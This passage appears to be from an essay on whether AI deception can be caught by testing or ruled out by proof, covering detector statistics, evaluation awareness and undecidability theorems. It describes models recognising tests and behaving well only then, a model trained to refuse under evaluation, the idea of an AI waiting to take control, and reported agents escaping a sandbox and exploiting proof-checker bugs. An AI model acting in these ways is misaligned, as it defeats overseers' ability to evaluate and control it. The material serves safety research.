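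In an earlier discussion of the institute's strategy, one commenter used a thought experiment to illustrate how such an audit might work. People lock a hostile AI in a room with an electricity meter and a nuclear bomb. The AI has to keep supplying the bomb with solutions to Bitcoin-style puzzles, each of which takes a predictable amount of computation. If the AI uses more electricity than the puzzles require, the bomb goes off, so the AI can only solve puzzles or shut itself down.

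In the practical version, the AI answers research questions instead of solving puzzles, and the auditors cut the power instead of blowing up the building. They estimate how much computation each answer should have taken and compare the estimate with the metered amount. To get a harmful answer past the auditors, the AI would need extra computation to find one that looked innocent and to invent a believable account of how it reached that answer.

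The commenter suggested that the auditors could make their security so complicated that deceiving them would take about a million times as much computation as the smallest amount they can notice. He thought the AI's chance of getting away with it would then be one in a million. But a ratio between two amounts of computation isn't a probability. If the auditors compared the figures once a second, an AI that kept its plotting just below the noticeable amount each second would finish in about twelve days without the auditors seeing anything unusual. A running total might catch it, but only if the auditors knew almost exactly how much computation the honest work should have taken.

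Another commenter doubted that they could know this, because an advanced AI would invent its own ways of searching for an answer, and nobody could say in advance how long those should take without asking the AI. The designer of the scheme replied that deciding to hide something is itself a computation and would leave traces in the AI's memory, and that the auditors could examine random moments in detail. He also advised against using neural networks and preferred kinds of AI whose contents people can read. That advice is of little use for auditing today's language models, which are neural networks.

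The experimenters' argument, put together from these exchanges, goes roughly like this:

1. To say that a detector catches deception is to make a claim about what a device does when people connect it to an AI.
2. People find out what devices do by building them and trying them out.
3. A theory that no experiment has checked may describe a device that nobody will ever build.
4. So researchers should build detectors and test them, and work out the theory as they go.

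The engineer supported the third step with the history of computing. A theorist had pointed out that Alan Turing worked out the basics of computer science before general-purpose computers existed. The engineer answered that Charles Babbage had designed one nearly a century earlier, and that it's much easier to find a theory for devices that people already know will work. Another commenter added that Konrad Zuse built the first working computer for practical purposes and may not have known about Turing's work.

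The theorist replied that people can specify what a component must do without knowing how it will work. For example, an electrician can wire a kitchen without knowing which kettle the owners will buy.

These examples don't help much with the second step, which is the weak one. Babbage's machine and a kettle behave the same whether or not somebody is testing them. A detector has no goals either, but the AI it watches may have some, and a detector that catches today's clumsy liars may miss a more skilful one. The theorist made the related point that methods that work on practical systems may fail for a far more capable AI in situations unlike anything in its training.

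The experimenters also thought that time was short. The designer of the electricity scheme expected human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, and remembered an estimate that provably friendly AI would take 50 to 70. If both figures were right, the proof would come decades too late. But an audit could be developed alongside the AI.

### One scenario or all of them

A test covers the cases that somebody tried, while a proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. The argument for requiring proof starts from this difference, but the person who stated it most clearly was arguing against proof. In a discussion in August 2019, they said that you can tell whether Bob is manipulating Alice by looking at their conversations, but that proving Bob will never manipulate anybody is a completely different task and probably impossible.

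A supporter of proof answered with the example of a program that sorts lists. Ten different numbers can come in 3,628,800 orders, but nobody needs to try them all to know that the program works. One simple program inserts each number in turn into its proper place among those already sorted. Each insertion keeps the sorted part in order, so the whole list is in order at the end. This argument works for a list of any length, and it uses the same idea the programmer needed to write the program, so the proof takes little extra work.

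The supporter expected AI to turn out the same way. Once people understood what it means for an AI to be aligned, they could build one whose design guarantees that it never deceives them, and a team of experts could complete the proof in a year or two.

The difficulty is that "sorted" has an exact definition and "deceptive" doesn't. The sceptic doubted that it ever would. People can agree that a man with no hair is bald without agreeing on how many hairs he would need to stop being bald. In the same way, they can test a detector on clear cases of deception even if they can't define the borderline ones. A proof needs a definition that settles those too. (Even with an exact definition, it is a further question whether any program could check every possible AI against it.)

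Another participant raised the familiar worry that an AI may pass its tests only because it is still too weak to do harm. An AI built to collect as many smiles as possible might make the scientists smile while it was in the laboratory, then fill the universe with cameras pointed at pictures of smiley faces once it escaped.

This is a good objection to tests that only look at behaviour, but the sceptic had in mind looking inside the AI to see, for instance, whether it checks if it could get away with deceiving people. They admitted this would need much better tools for understanding an AI's internal computations than anyone had in 2019. But they thought anyone who says only proof will do must explain why such tools are impossible or why they wouldn't be enough.

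The supporter answered that proofs matter mainly as a sign of understanding. Without them, people probably don't understand the system well enough to predict whether it is safe. The sceptic replied that other fields rely on tests, such as wind tunnel and crash tests. The supporter said that engineers start from the principles that govern a design, then test it to catch simple mistakes or oversights. Engineers can make a beam twice as strong if they are unsure how strong it needs to be, but nobody knows which number to double in an AI.

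That seems right about AI systems, but it weakens the case for insisting on proof. If what people lack is understanding, experiments that provide it should be as useful as a proof.

### Are safeguards either unnecessary or insufficient?

A commenter on the announcement of the institute's forum argued against tools and all other special precautions. The commenter said that such precautions, like letting an AI only give advice, are unnecessary if the AI is provably safe and insufficient if it isn't safe. By the same argument, a deception detector would be pointless, since it would add nothing to a safe AI and couldn't make a dangerous one safe.

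Both halves of this argument are too hasty. An AI may be safe without anyone having proved it, and people who don't know whether theirs is safe have good reason to want a detector. An insufficient precaution can also be worth having, as a seat belt is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new AI is scheming and would cause a catastrophe if deployed. If the developers don't deploy an AI that the detector flags, a detector that misses 30% of schemers would cut the risk to 3%, which is still too high but a large improvement.

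Precautions are still necessary even when there is a proof. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky, one commenter offered cryptography as a field where people prove things before they rely on them. Another pointed out that an encryption scheme can still fail after a hundred researchers have checked the proof. For example, the proof may assume a reliable source of random numbers, or leave out how long the computer takes to do each step. An attacker who measures these times can sometimes work out the secret key.

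The argument is stronger if the AI can keep trying. A safeguard that stops 99% of independent attempts has only about a 37% chance of stopping a hundred in a row, and a clever AI wouldn't choose its attempts at random. A safeguard might also encourage people to take more risks. If a company deployed five such systems instead of one because it had the detector in the example above, and their risks were independent, the total risk would be about 14%, which is higher than the risk from one system with no detector.

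### What people mean when they ask for proof

The person who doubted that anyone could prove Bob harmless had started the 2019 discussion by asking what people meant when they said that powerful AI needs "proof-level guarantees". They could mean either of two things:

- The normative claim is that it would be irresponsible to build powerful AI before proving that it will be beneficial, because the possible harm is so great.
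- The empirical claim is that if people run a powerful AI without something like a proof, catastrophe is nearly inevitable.

You can accept either the empirical claim or the normative claim without the other. For example, a restaurant shouldn't serve wild mushrooms that nobody has identified, but most people who ate them would probably be fine. The questioner had met people who said they agreed with the empirical claim but turned out, on further discussion, to mean the normative one.

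The questioner also described, and disagreed with, a short argument for the empirical claim. According to this argument, powerful AI will change the world so much that the result will be either very good or very bad. Human values are easy to get slightly wrong, and most ways of getting them wrong are very bad, so a bad result is much more likely, and only a proof could rule out all the bad results. The questioner thought this might be right if people had to write down a complete goal and give it to a machine that pursued it perfectly, but people have other options.

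The participant who brought up sorting did believe the empirical claim, and compared a powerful AI to a genie, arguing that nobody would trust a wish to have no loopholes just because it sounded all right and had passed a few tests. Another held a weaker version, that catastrophe without proof is fairly likely but far from certain. A researcher whose views appeared in a newsletter gave about a 10% chance that any design not based on mathematical principles would be unsafe.

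A different problem with the normative claim is that the people who accept it may not be the ones who decide whether to deploy AI. The questioner expected developers to deploy human-level AI with less confidence than they should have, whatever anyone proved, and so saw little reason to settle what they should do. That question matters more to people who hope to influence those decisions. MIRI, as Yudkowsky's institute is now known, said in its 2024 strategy update that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research from then on.

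The two claims lead to different conclusions about detectors. Someone who accepts only the normative claim would object if a company used an unproven detector to justify releasing a dangerous AI, but could welcome the same detector as a check on AIs that companies would release anyway. Someone who accepts the empirical claim would expect the detector to make almost no difference.

### Whether smaller failures will come first

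One reason to reject the empirical claim is that people may get a warning. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (August 2019), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that gradual progress would let people correct AI systems along the way. He thought the systems would probably fail in ways short of human extinction first, and that people would presumably learn from those failures. The questioner in the forum discussion gave the same reason, and thought the disagreement might depend on whether people would fix the underlying problem or only treat its symptoms.

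A participant who favoured mathematical analysis saw no reason to expect every problem of a very capable AI to show up first in a weaker one. A system might pursue a goal close to what people want, and behave well until it is clever enough to exploit the difference. The questioner replied that people had already seen this with recommendation software, which pursued clicks as a stand-in for what users wanted, so developers would know to look for it.

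Someone else worried about failures that nobody would notice, such as an AI secretly copying itself. People might also underestimate an AI because it was bad at something easy, such as holding a conversation, even though it could carry out a sophisticated secret plan. The questioner expected long-term planning to be one of the last abilities AI systems would acquire, but the other participant thought AIs were already better planners than people and lacked only a good enough picture of the world.

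Deception is a hard case for the argument from warnings, because only failed deceptions give any warning. For the argument to work, people would have to catch some early attempts while AIs were still bad at deceiving them. The questioner thought people could do this, since an AI that works against its users must at some point have learned that this was worth doing, and people might notice it learning. But the questioner conceded that this argument couldn't make anyone more than 99% confident.

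### Choosing what to prove, and what else to try

Even a complete proof would rely on somebody's judgement. To prove that running an AI will be beneficial, people would first have to define "beneficial" mathematically, and no theorem can establish that the definition is correct. One participant in the 2019 discussion said that people could gain confidence in it only by having many competent researchers look for flaws and find none. They could examine the AI's design in the same way, prove or test narrower claims about it, and might end up about equally confident.

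The participant thought the formal approach had an advantage because researchers would have to examine only the definition, not the whole AI. But finding the proof might take a lot of work, and the AI might have to be less capable for a proof to be possible. They thought it was too early to say which approach was better.

Several participants objected to the choice between proof and testing. One said that people catch flights without either proving that they will get on board or learning by trial and error, and that evolutionary biologists often reason about things they can neither prove nor test. The participant who favoured mathematical analysis agreed that the choice was false, but thought that such reasoning was better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. A rough argument may be enough to stop people from switching on a powerful AI, but they should want a much stronger one before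 going ahead.

The most detailed compromise was to prove that an AI is safe in a mathematical model, then use experiments to check the model's assumptions. Its proponent argued that experiments alone can't show how far results from today's AIs will apply to much more capable ones, which the theory is meant to make predictable. Ideally, people would also prove that the theorem holds for the code they actually run.

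For a deception detector, the positions come down to different demands:

| Position | Evidence it would accept that a detector works | What would still worry its supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Build and test | A working detector that catches deception in realistic trials, including by AIs that try to evade it | A theory that nobody has tried on a real system |
| Prove first | A proof, from a sound definition of deception, that covers every case the AI could meet | Good results on AIs too weak to cause serious harm |
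| Combine the two | A proof about a model of the AI, with experiments that support the model's assumptions | A gap between the model and the code that people actually run |

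## What passing tests can and cannot establish

Researchers testing a deception detector have to decide how many tests are enough. If the detector catches every statement in a set of known lies, it may be excellent, or it may be mediocre and have passed by chance.

### How many lies a detector has to catch

A detector that misses a share p of all lies will catch n lies in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. With a miss rate of 10%, it would still catch ten in a row about 35% of the time, so a perfect score on ten lies isn't worth much. To put a limit on the miss rate, statisticians work out how high it could be before a perfect score became too unlikely to take seriously. The usual cut-off is 5%:

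1. Set (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

After a perfect score on 3,000 lies, the limit is 0.1%. A detector with a higher miss rate than that would have had less than a 5% chance of catching them all. (The limit covers misses only. A light that is always red would also catch all 3,000.)

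To support Friedenbach's miss rate of 10^-40 in this way, researchers would need to test the detector on about 3 × 10^40 lies. At a billion per second, this would take about 10^24 years, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

A fleet of aircraft makes so many flights that even a very low failure rate can be too high. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion. Running a single copy until it failed once would take more than a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at the same time would still take 114 years. A deception detector doesn't need to be that reliable, but even a 0.1% failure rate may be too high if an AI has many chances to lie.

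Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. They argued that someone with no prior opinion of a program who watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it even odds of failing in the next 1,000. To give it even odds of lasting a million hours, that person would need to have been nearly that confident before the test began. Likewise, someone with no prior opinion of a deception detector who sees it make 3,000 catches without a miss should give it roughly even odds of catching the next 3,000.

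### Which lies go into the test

The 3/n limit holds only if the lies used in testing come from the same distribution as the lies the detector will be used on. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software, noting that an operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another because people use it differently.

It is hard to collect representative test cases for deception. Researchers can collect lies that they told a model to tell or that they caught, but the detector has to work on lies that nobody asked for and nobody has noticed. The upper limit that a test puts on the miss rate applies to the first two kinds. Whether it applies to the others depends on how similar they are to the collected lies, and collecting more of the first two kinds doesn't show whether they are similar enough.

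Rare cases are a problem even when the sample is fair. Littlewood and Strigini describe a control system that its developers repeatedly tested and repaired. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The common faults had shown up early, and the remaining ones were rare. In data on some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A deception detector will probably improve in the same way, as its developers fix the blind spots they run into most often and leave the unusual ones.

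A failed test is much more informative than a passed one. If the detector classifies a known lie as honest, its miss rate isn't zero, however many lies it catches later. Repairing it produces a different detector. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that developers can only become confident it hasn't by running the repaired program for a long time. So if a detector misses the 2,000th lie and its developers adjust it, they can't count the first 1,999 catches as evidence for the new version. Running the old lies again helps only a little if they used those lies to make the adjustment.

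### Sixty tests and a model that recognises them

When people test an AI itself, by giving it chances to deceive them and seeing whether it takes any, the AI can react to the test, whereas a recorded lie can't react to a detector.

Suppose that of 1,000 models, 100 are deceptive and 900 are honest. Honest models pass every test. A deceptive model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well on them. On the other 10%, the testers catch it half the time, so it passes any one test with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%. The testers give every model 60 tests and keep the ones that pass them all.

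Suppose first that recognising one test doesn't change a model's chance of recognising the next. The chance that a deceptive model passes all 60 is then 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Around five deceptive models pass along with the 900 honest ones, so a model that passes every test has about a 0.5% chance of being deceptive, down from 10% before testing.

Suppose that each deceptive model recognises either all of the tests or none of them. Ninety of the 100 deceptive models recognise all 60 tests and pass, and the testers almost certainly catch the other ten. That leaves 90 deceptive models among the 990 that pass, or about 9%. Running 6,000 more tests of the same kind wouldn't change this figure.

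The models in both cases recognise the same share of tests on average. But in the first case a typical deceptive model fails to recognise about six tests and can pass those only by luck, while in the second most deceptive models recognise every test. Real tests probably fall somewhere in between, depending on how much they have in common. If all 60 came from the same template, with the same tidy formatting and the same fictional company, a model that recognised one would probably recognise the rest.

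Testers therefore gain more from a few tests of a new kind than from many of the old kind. If the 990 remaining models took six more tests that none of them could recognise, and each test caught half of the deceptive models that the earlier tests had missed, only one or two deceptive models would be left. The chance that a remaining model was deceptive would fall from 9% to about 0.16%.

In this example, a single failure would show that a model is dishonest, because honest models never fail. But a real model that fails a test could have been deceiving the testers, playing a role or making a mistake. It has certainly behaved badly in that case, which is a fault whatever the reason, but the testers still have to find out why.

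### How often models recognise a test

The 90% in the example is invented, but researchers have measured evaluation awareness in several ways. The simplest is to read what a model writes while it reasons. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites two early results from this method. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs on such tests. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

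A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so Li and colleagues questioned 12 models directly about 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. One question was whether anybody would be harmed if the answer in the transcript were subtly wrong. They scored each model by AUROC, which is how often the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three companies' model families scored highest in its family.

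The AUROC of 0.89 can't replace the 90% in the example, because AUROC measures how well a model ranks transcripts, not how often it recognises a test while taking it. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without prompting. That limit would not hold if a model pretended not to recognise tests, which they didn't check for. The transcripts also contain clues that have little to do with testing. For instance, every model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more like ordinary use than those with other systems.

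Other researchers look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers used the difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of prompt to build a probe, which is a simple measure of how strongly a pattern is present. In all six models, the probe separated real conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model thought it was being tested.

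The benchmark questions also differ from real conversations in subject and style, so the probe may partly have detected those differences. Still, when Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened the test-like pattern, models became more likely to talk about being tested, which suggests that the pattern is related to awareness of being tested. Testers therefore can't assume a model is unaware of a test because it hasn't mentioned one.

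Models can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it, and the evidence on whether their behaviour changes is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this in September 2025 in models trained not to scheme. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises such findings as showing that explicit reasoning about being tested can reduce covert actions, and that removing this reasoning can increase them. Some of the good behaviour therefore depended on the model thinking it was being tested. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, so most complied with requests about equally often whether or not they seemed to be under observation. It also cites a 2026 finding that models' stated awareness of being tested has little effect on their behaviour.

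These results are reassuring about most current models, but they are weak evidence about a deceptive one. A deceptive model has a reason to behave differently when it notices it is being tested, and an honest model doesn't, so an average over mostly honest models would hardly reveal the deceptive one. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model for misalignment because the model talked about being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

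### Two AIs that behave the same in every test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut exhaust fumes while they ran. An inspector could have repeated the test many times without learning how much the cars polluted on the road.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this idea into a theorem about AI. An evaluator exchanges messages with an AI, which chooses each response on the basis of the conversation so far and of any cue that tends to go with being tested, such as the wording of its instructions. The theorem makes three assumptions:

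- The evaluator sees only a finite set of possible conversations.
- The AI's behaviour can depend on the cue.
- There are two possible AIs that behave identically in all the conversations the evaluator can see and differently in some others.

Therefore, no test based on those conversations can show which of the two AIs the evaluator has. The probability of any particular conversation is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the AI's responses. Both AIs give each response with the same probability, so every possible record is equally likely from either. By Bayes' rule, the results leave the odds between the two unchanged, as also happens with the 90 models that recognise all 60 tests.

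The theorem's conclusion follows nearly entirely from the third assumption. If two AIs behave identically in every test, tests can't tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro argues that such pairs exist because a finite set of tests can't fix what a large model does everywhere else. That is plausible, but the same limit applies to almost anything people learn from experience. A kettle could boil water normally 5,000 times and then explode, but nobody worries about this because kettle factories have no tendency to make such a kettle. The theorem doesn't address the more important question of how likely AI training is to produce the bad member of the pair.

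Santos-Grueiro shows that it isn't hard to deliberately produce a model that behaves differently under evaluation. He trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples to output "REFUSE" when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and "COMPLY" when told that it was deployed. It did this 100% of the time on new prompts with the same instructions. This counters the expectation that training will avoid such complicated behaviour, although the model only had to choose between two labels, and the training rewarded that choice directly.

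The model also usually failed to give the intended label when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. It gave that label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and gave no valid label in two thirds of them. Of the 1,440 reworded instructions that meant "you are deployed", only one produced "COMPLY". A tester who had varied the wording would have noticed something odd, but probably would not have discovered what the model did when deployed.

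He also shows that if the AI can tell testing from use only through the cue, its behaviour in the two settings can't differ by more than √(2I), where I is the amount of information the cue carries about the setting. If the cue carries 0.7% as much information as a perfect one, no response can be more than about 10 percentage points more likely in use than in tests. This gives developers a good reason to make tests look like ordinary work.

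But the limit applies to behaviour as a whole, so it can miss rare events. Suppose an AI behaves the same in use as in tests, except possibly on the one task in 1,000 that gives it access to something it could never reach in a test, such as the controls of a real power station. Its overall behaviour would differ by at most 0.1%, but over a million tasks it would have 1,000 opportunities to misuse that access.

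### The laboratory and the decisive case

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives four reasons why testing an AI is harder than crash-testing a car. Karnofsky names the first after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while hiding his use of banned drugs. Suppose developers find a model lying, change its training, and then find fewer lies. The model may have become more honest, become a better liar, or learned to lie only when nobody is likely to catch it. Karnofsky notes that the last outcome would be quite useful if developers could audit the model often enough in real use.

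He illustrates the second problem with *King Lear*, in which two of Lear's daughters flatter him while he is deciding how to divide his kingdom and turn on him once they have it. An AI likewise has a reason to behave well, whatever it wants, while people can still modify it or shut it down, but it loses that reason once it could take control. He compares the third problem to studying human medicine using only mice, because the AIs available when he wrote were not capable of much deception. That problem has eased, since researchers can now study covert actions in real models. The fourth problem is that AIs may become far more capable than people, and then nobody would know what to test for.

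Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, make the *King Lear* problem central to their case. They argue that developers have to align an AI before it is able to kill everyone, and that the alignment has to hold once it is able to. People can safely test an AI only before it has that ability, and no laboratory can fully reproduce the situation it will be in afterward. Similarly, you wouldn't learn much about how a colleague would run a country by making him the pretend dictator of a small town, because he would know that the townspeople could still throw him out.

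Researchers could try to convince an AI in a laboratory that it has a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the researchers would need a theory of how the AI thinks to know whether it was convinced, and another to know whether a more capable successor would think the same way. Neither theory could be tested in the situation where it matters most.

Every new situation differs from the old ones in some way, but most differences are harmless. A machine that works in America usually works in Australia. To show that tests are misleading, you have to show that the new situation differs in a way that affects the behaviour in question. A chance of success clearly affects how an AI with hidden goals behaves, because it has been waiting for that chance, but having more power may change very little for an AI without such goals. So laboratory tests can't rule out an AI that is waiting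 for its chance, but that doesn't mean developers are likely to have built one.

### Better tests, internal evidence and early warnings

One response is to make the tests harder to recognise. Researchers exposed the Volkswagen cars by measuring their exhaust on ordinary roads, and developers can do something similar with AI. Li and colleagues discuss a method that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025, in which testers take a real conversation, remove the last response and have a new model write its own. The user's request is genuine, but the new model may still find clues in the rest of the conversation. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of such conversations, models still rated them differently depending on which system had originally taken part.

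Realistic tests would help a great deal with everyday deception, such as lying about whether a program works, because the test can be almost the same as the real task. They would help less with an attempt to take control, because developers can't put an AI in charge of a real power station to see what it does.

Another response, which Santos-Grueiro favours, is to use white-box evidence. Two AIs that behave identically in every test may still compute their answers differently, so an evaluator who can see the computations may be able to tell them apart. Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which changing the internal patterns connected with test awareness changed safety-related behaviour. The method is still crude. When Heidari and colleagues altered the patterns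 too strongly, one of their models returned empty answers.

Karnofsky suggests that if white-box methods could reliably show that an AI wasn't lying, people could ask it whether a given AI would disempower humans if it had the chance. But an honest AI might not know the answer, even about itself. Researchers would also first have to show that the white-box method was reliable by testing it on lies collected in a laboratory. The 3/n limit would apply to those tests too, as would the doubt about whether they used the right lies.

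The remaining response is that developers won't move AIs straight from simulated tests to positions of great power. They will give each generation somewhat more responsibility than the last, so a deceptive AI would have to hide its intentions perfectly at every stage. It would be strange for an AI to manage that while still making mistakes at everything else, including coding. This is a stronger version of the argument that smaller failures will come first, because it relies on real use as well as tests.

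The warnings won't help much if developers treat only the symptoms, for example by making a failure rare enough that customers stop complaining and then training a more capable model in which the same problem is harder to see. A long record of success is also weaker evidence than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method of building software that has worked n times out of n. Someone with no prior opinion of the method should put the probability that it works the next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a way of training honest AIs had succeeded on five generations in a row, that probability would be six in seven, or about 86%. Even this assumes that the sixth generation is like the first five, which it wouldn't be if it were the first that could realistically take control.

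## What theorems say about proving that a system does not deceive

Nobody can write a program that reads the code of any AI system and always reports correctly whether the system will ever deceive anyone. Results that go back to the mathematician Alan Turing in 1936 show that this is impossible even for acts that are much easier to define than deception. People can still prove that a particular system is safe, but first they have to define what they want to rule out.

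### Why no program can check every program

The halting problem is to tell whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing showed that no program can do this for all programs. Suppose one could. Someone could then write a program that feeds its own code to this predictor and does the opposite of what is predicted. It would run forever if the prediction is "stops" and stop if the prediction is "runs forever", so the predictor would be wrong either way.

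Now suppose a company buys a checker that can supposedly tell whether any program will ever delete the company's backups:

1. Take any program M, and ask whether M ever stops.
2. Write a new program that starts by running M in a simulation, where M can't touch the backups.
3. Add an instruction at the end that deletes the backups once M has stopped.
4. The new program deletes the backups if M stops, and never deletes them if M runs forever.
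5. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether M stops.
6. A checker that was right about every program would solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

The forbidden act that the program would commit after simulating M could be sending someone a lie. Kang and Kim (2026) state in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that the argument works only if simulating M neither commits that act nor prevents the program from committing it afterwards.

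Even a short, readable program can be hard to certify as safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it, and nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18. The program passed every test that Pérez-Acle gave it, up to a million steps, but certifying that it will never open the safe would require proving the conjecture.

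### What this leaves open

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but developers can still prove that some particular programs are safe. A pocket calculator, for example, has no instruction that could delete a company's backups. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that developers should build AI systems from operations already proved to be aligned, and make sure the systems always stop, instead of trying to check an arbitrary system afterwards.

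Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that such a guarantee covers only one fixed system. If an AI rewrites its own code, no algorithm can tell in every case whether the next version will still be safe. He concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. That seems too strong, because some self-modifying systems may still be provably safe even if no method works for all of them. For example, an AI might install a new version only if it comes with a safety proof that a fixed checker accepts. Gumbau Mezquita rightly counts requirements like this as a sacrifice, since the AI would have to reject any improvement that nobody could prove safe.

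Real computers also have limited memory, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to them. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, and a checker could in principle go through them all. But 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters, already allow about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Language models pose the same problem. Suppose a model reads prompts of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, and always stops after a fixed number of steps. A checker with unlimited time could find out whether the model ever gives a forbidden answer by trying all of the roughly 10^470 possible prompts.

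A time limit on the program doesn't make checking fast either. Suppose the gatekeeper only needs to know whether a program will open the safe within an hour. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole hour on some programs, so in the worst case it is little faster than running the program in a sandbox. The proof uses another contrary program, which runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. A faster checker must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer.

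Such programs seem rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random and found that about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length, excluding programs whose behaviour he couldn't determine. This is reassuring about programs that are unsafe by accident, but an AI trying to get a program past a checker wouldn't write it at random.

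### A claim about every run

Kang and Kim's preprint is about two events in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by one of its models. According to Kang and Kim, the two events differed in what people wanted to be true, but the method was the same. An AI produced many candidates, either programs meant to break in or texts meant to prove a theorem, and ordinary software checked which ones worked.

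Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P does the forbidden thing when somebody runs it on input x for s steps. Anyone can check this by running P for s steps. The claim that P is safe is then:

Safe(P): for every x and every s, not Viol(P, x, s).

The claim that a system never deceives has a form logicians call Π1, meaning that a checkable condition holds in every case. Tests can refute such a claim by finding one bad run but can't confirm it with any finite number of good ones, because there are always more inputs and longer runs.

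A claim that a checkable example exists is called Σ1 ("sigma one"). "This theorem has a proof" is such a claim, because a single proof establishes it. Since proofs are finite texts, a program could check every possible text in order of length. It would eventually find a proof if one exists, though perhaps not in anyone's lifetime, and would otherwise run forever. Even after a long search that has found nothing, we can't tell from the search alone whether a proof exists.

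Kang and Kim show that the problem remains even if a more capable AI tries the promising texts first. Any search that gives up at some computable limit will give up on infinitely many theorems that have proofs. If there were only finitely many such mistakes, somebody could add a list of them to the program, which would then be right about every theorem, and that is impossible. By the same argument, an AI that looks for ways to break into programs will wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe ones. The result doesn't show how many of those programs anybody would use.

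A safety claim covers infinitely many runs, but its proof can be short. The usual method is to find an invariant, which is a property that holds at the start, survives every step, and rules out the forbidden event. For example, a chess bishop that starts on a white square can never reach a black one, because every diagonal move leads to a square of the same colour.

Some safe programs cannot be proved safe in a given mathematical theory, and there is no rule for when to stop looking for a proof. Kang and Kim therefore recommend designing a system together with its safety proof, as the makers of verified software do. This is discouraging for anyone trying to prove a language model safe, because training produces billions of numbers that nobody chose with a proof in mind. A useful invariant may exist, but people may have no practical way to find it.

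### From an accepted proof to a safe system

Suppose somebody does find a proof and a computer accepts it. Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before anyone can conclude that the deployed system is safe:

- **Sound checker:** the program that checks proofs accepts only valid ones.
- **Consistent theory:** the axioms behind the proof don't lead to a contradiction.
- **Adequate definitions:** the formula expresses what people meant by "safe".
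- **Faithful model:** the deployed system can't do anything that the mathematical model leaves out.

Proof checkers have bugs. Lean, the checker that OpenAI used for many of its manuscripts, needed several repairs in 2026 after AI systems helped find faults in its core. An OpenAI agent turned one fault into two ways of proving a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. A deceptive AI could use a bug like that to get an invalid safety proof accepted. People can reduce the risk by checking the proof again with an independent program, or by keeping the checker's core small enough to read.

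Consistency is probably the least worrying condition. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so some trust has to remain. But if a theory proves a safety claim, its consistency is enough to make the claim true. If the program were unsafe, it would have a bad run, which the theory could confirm step by step. The theory would then prove both that the program is safe and that it isn't. Mathematicians already rely on the same few theories for all their work, whereas every new AI system comes with a new safety claim.

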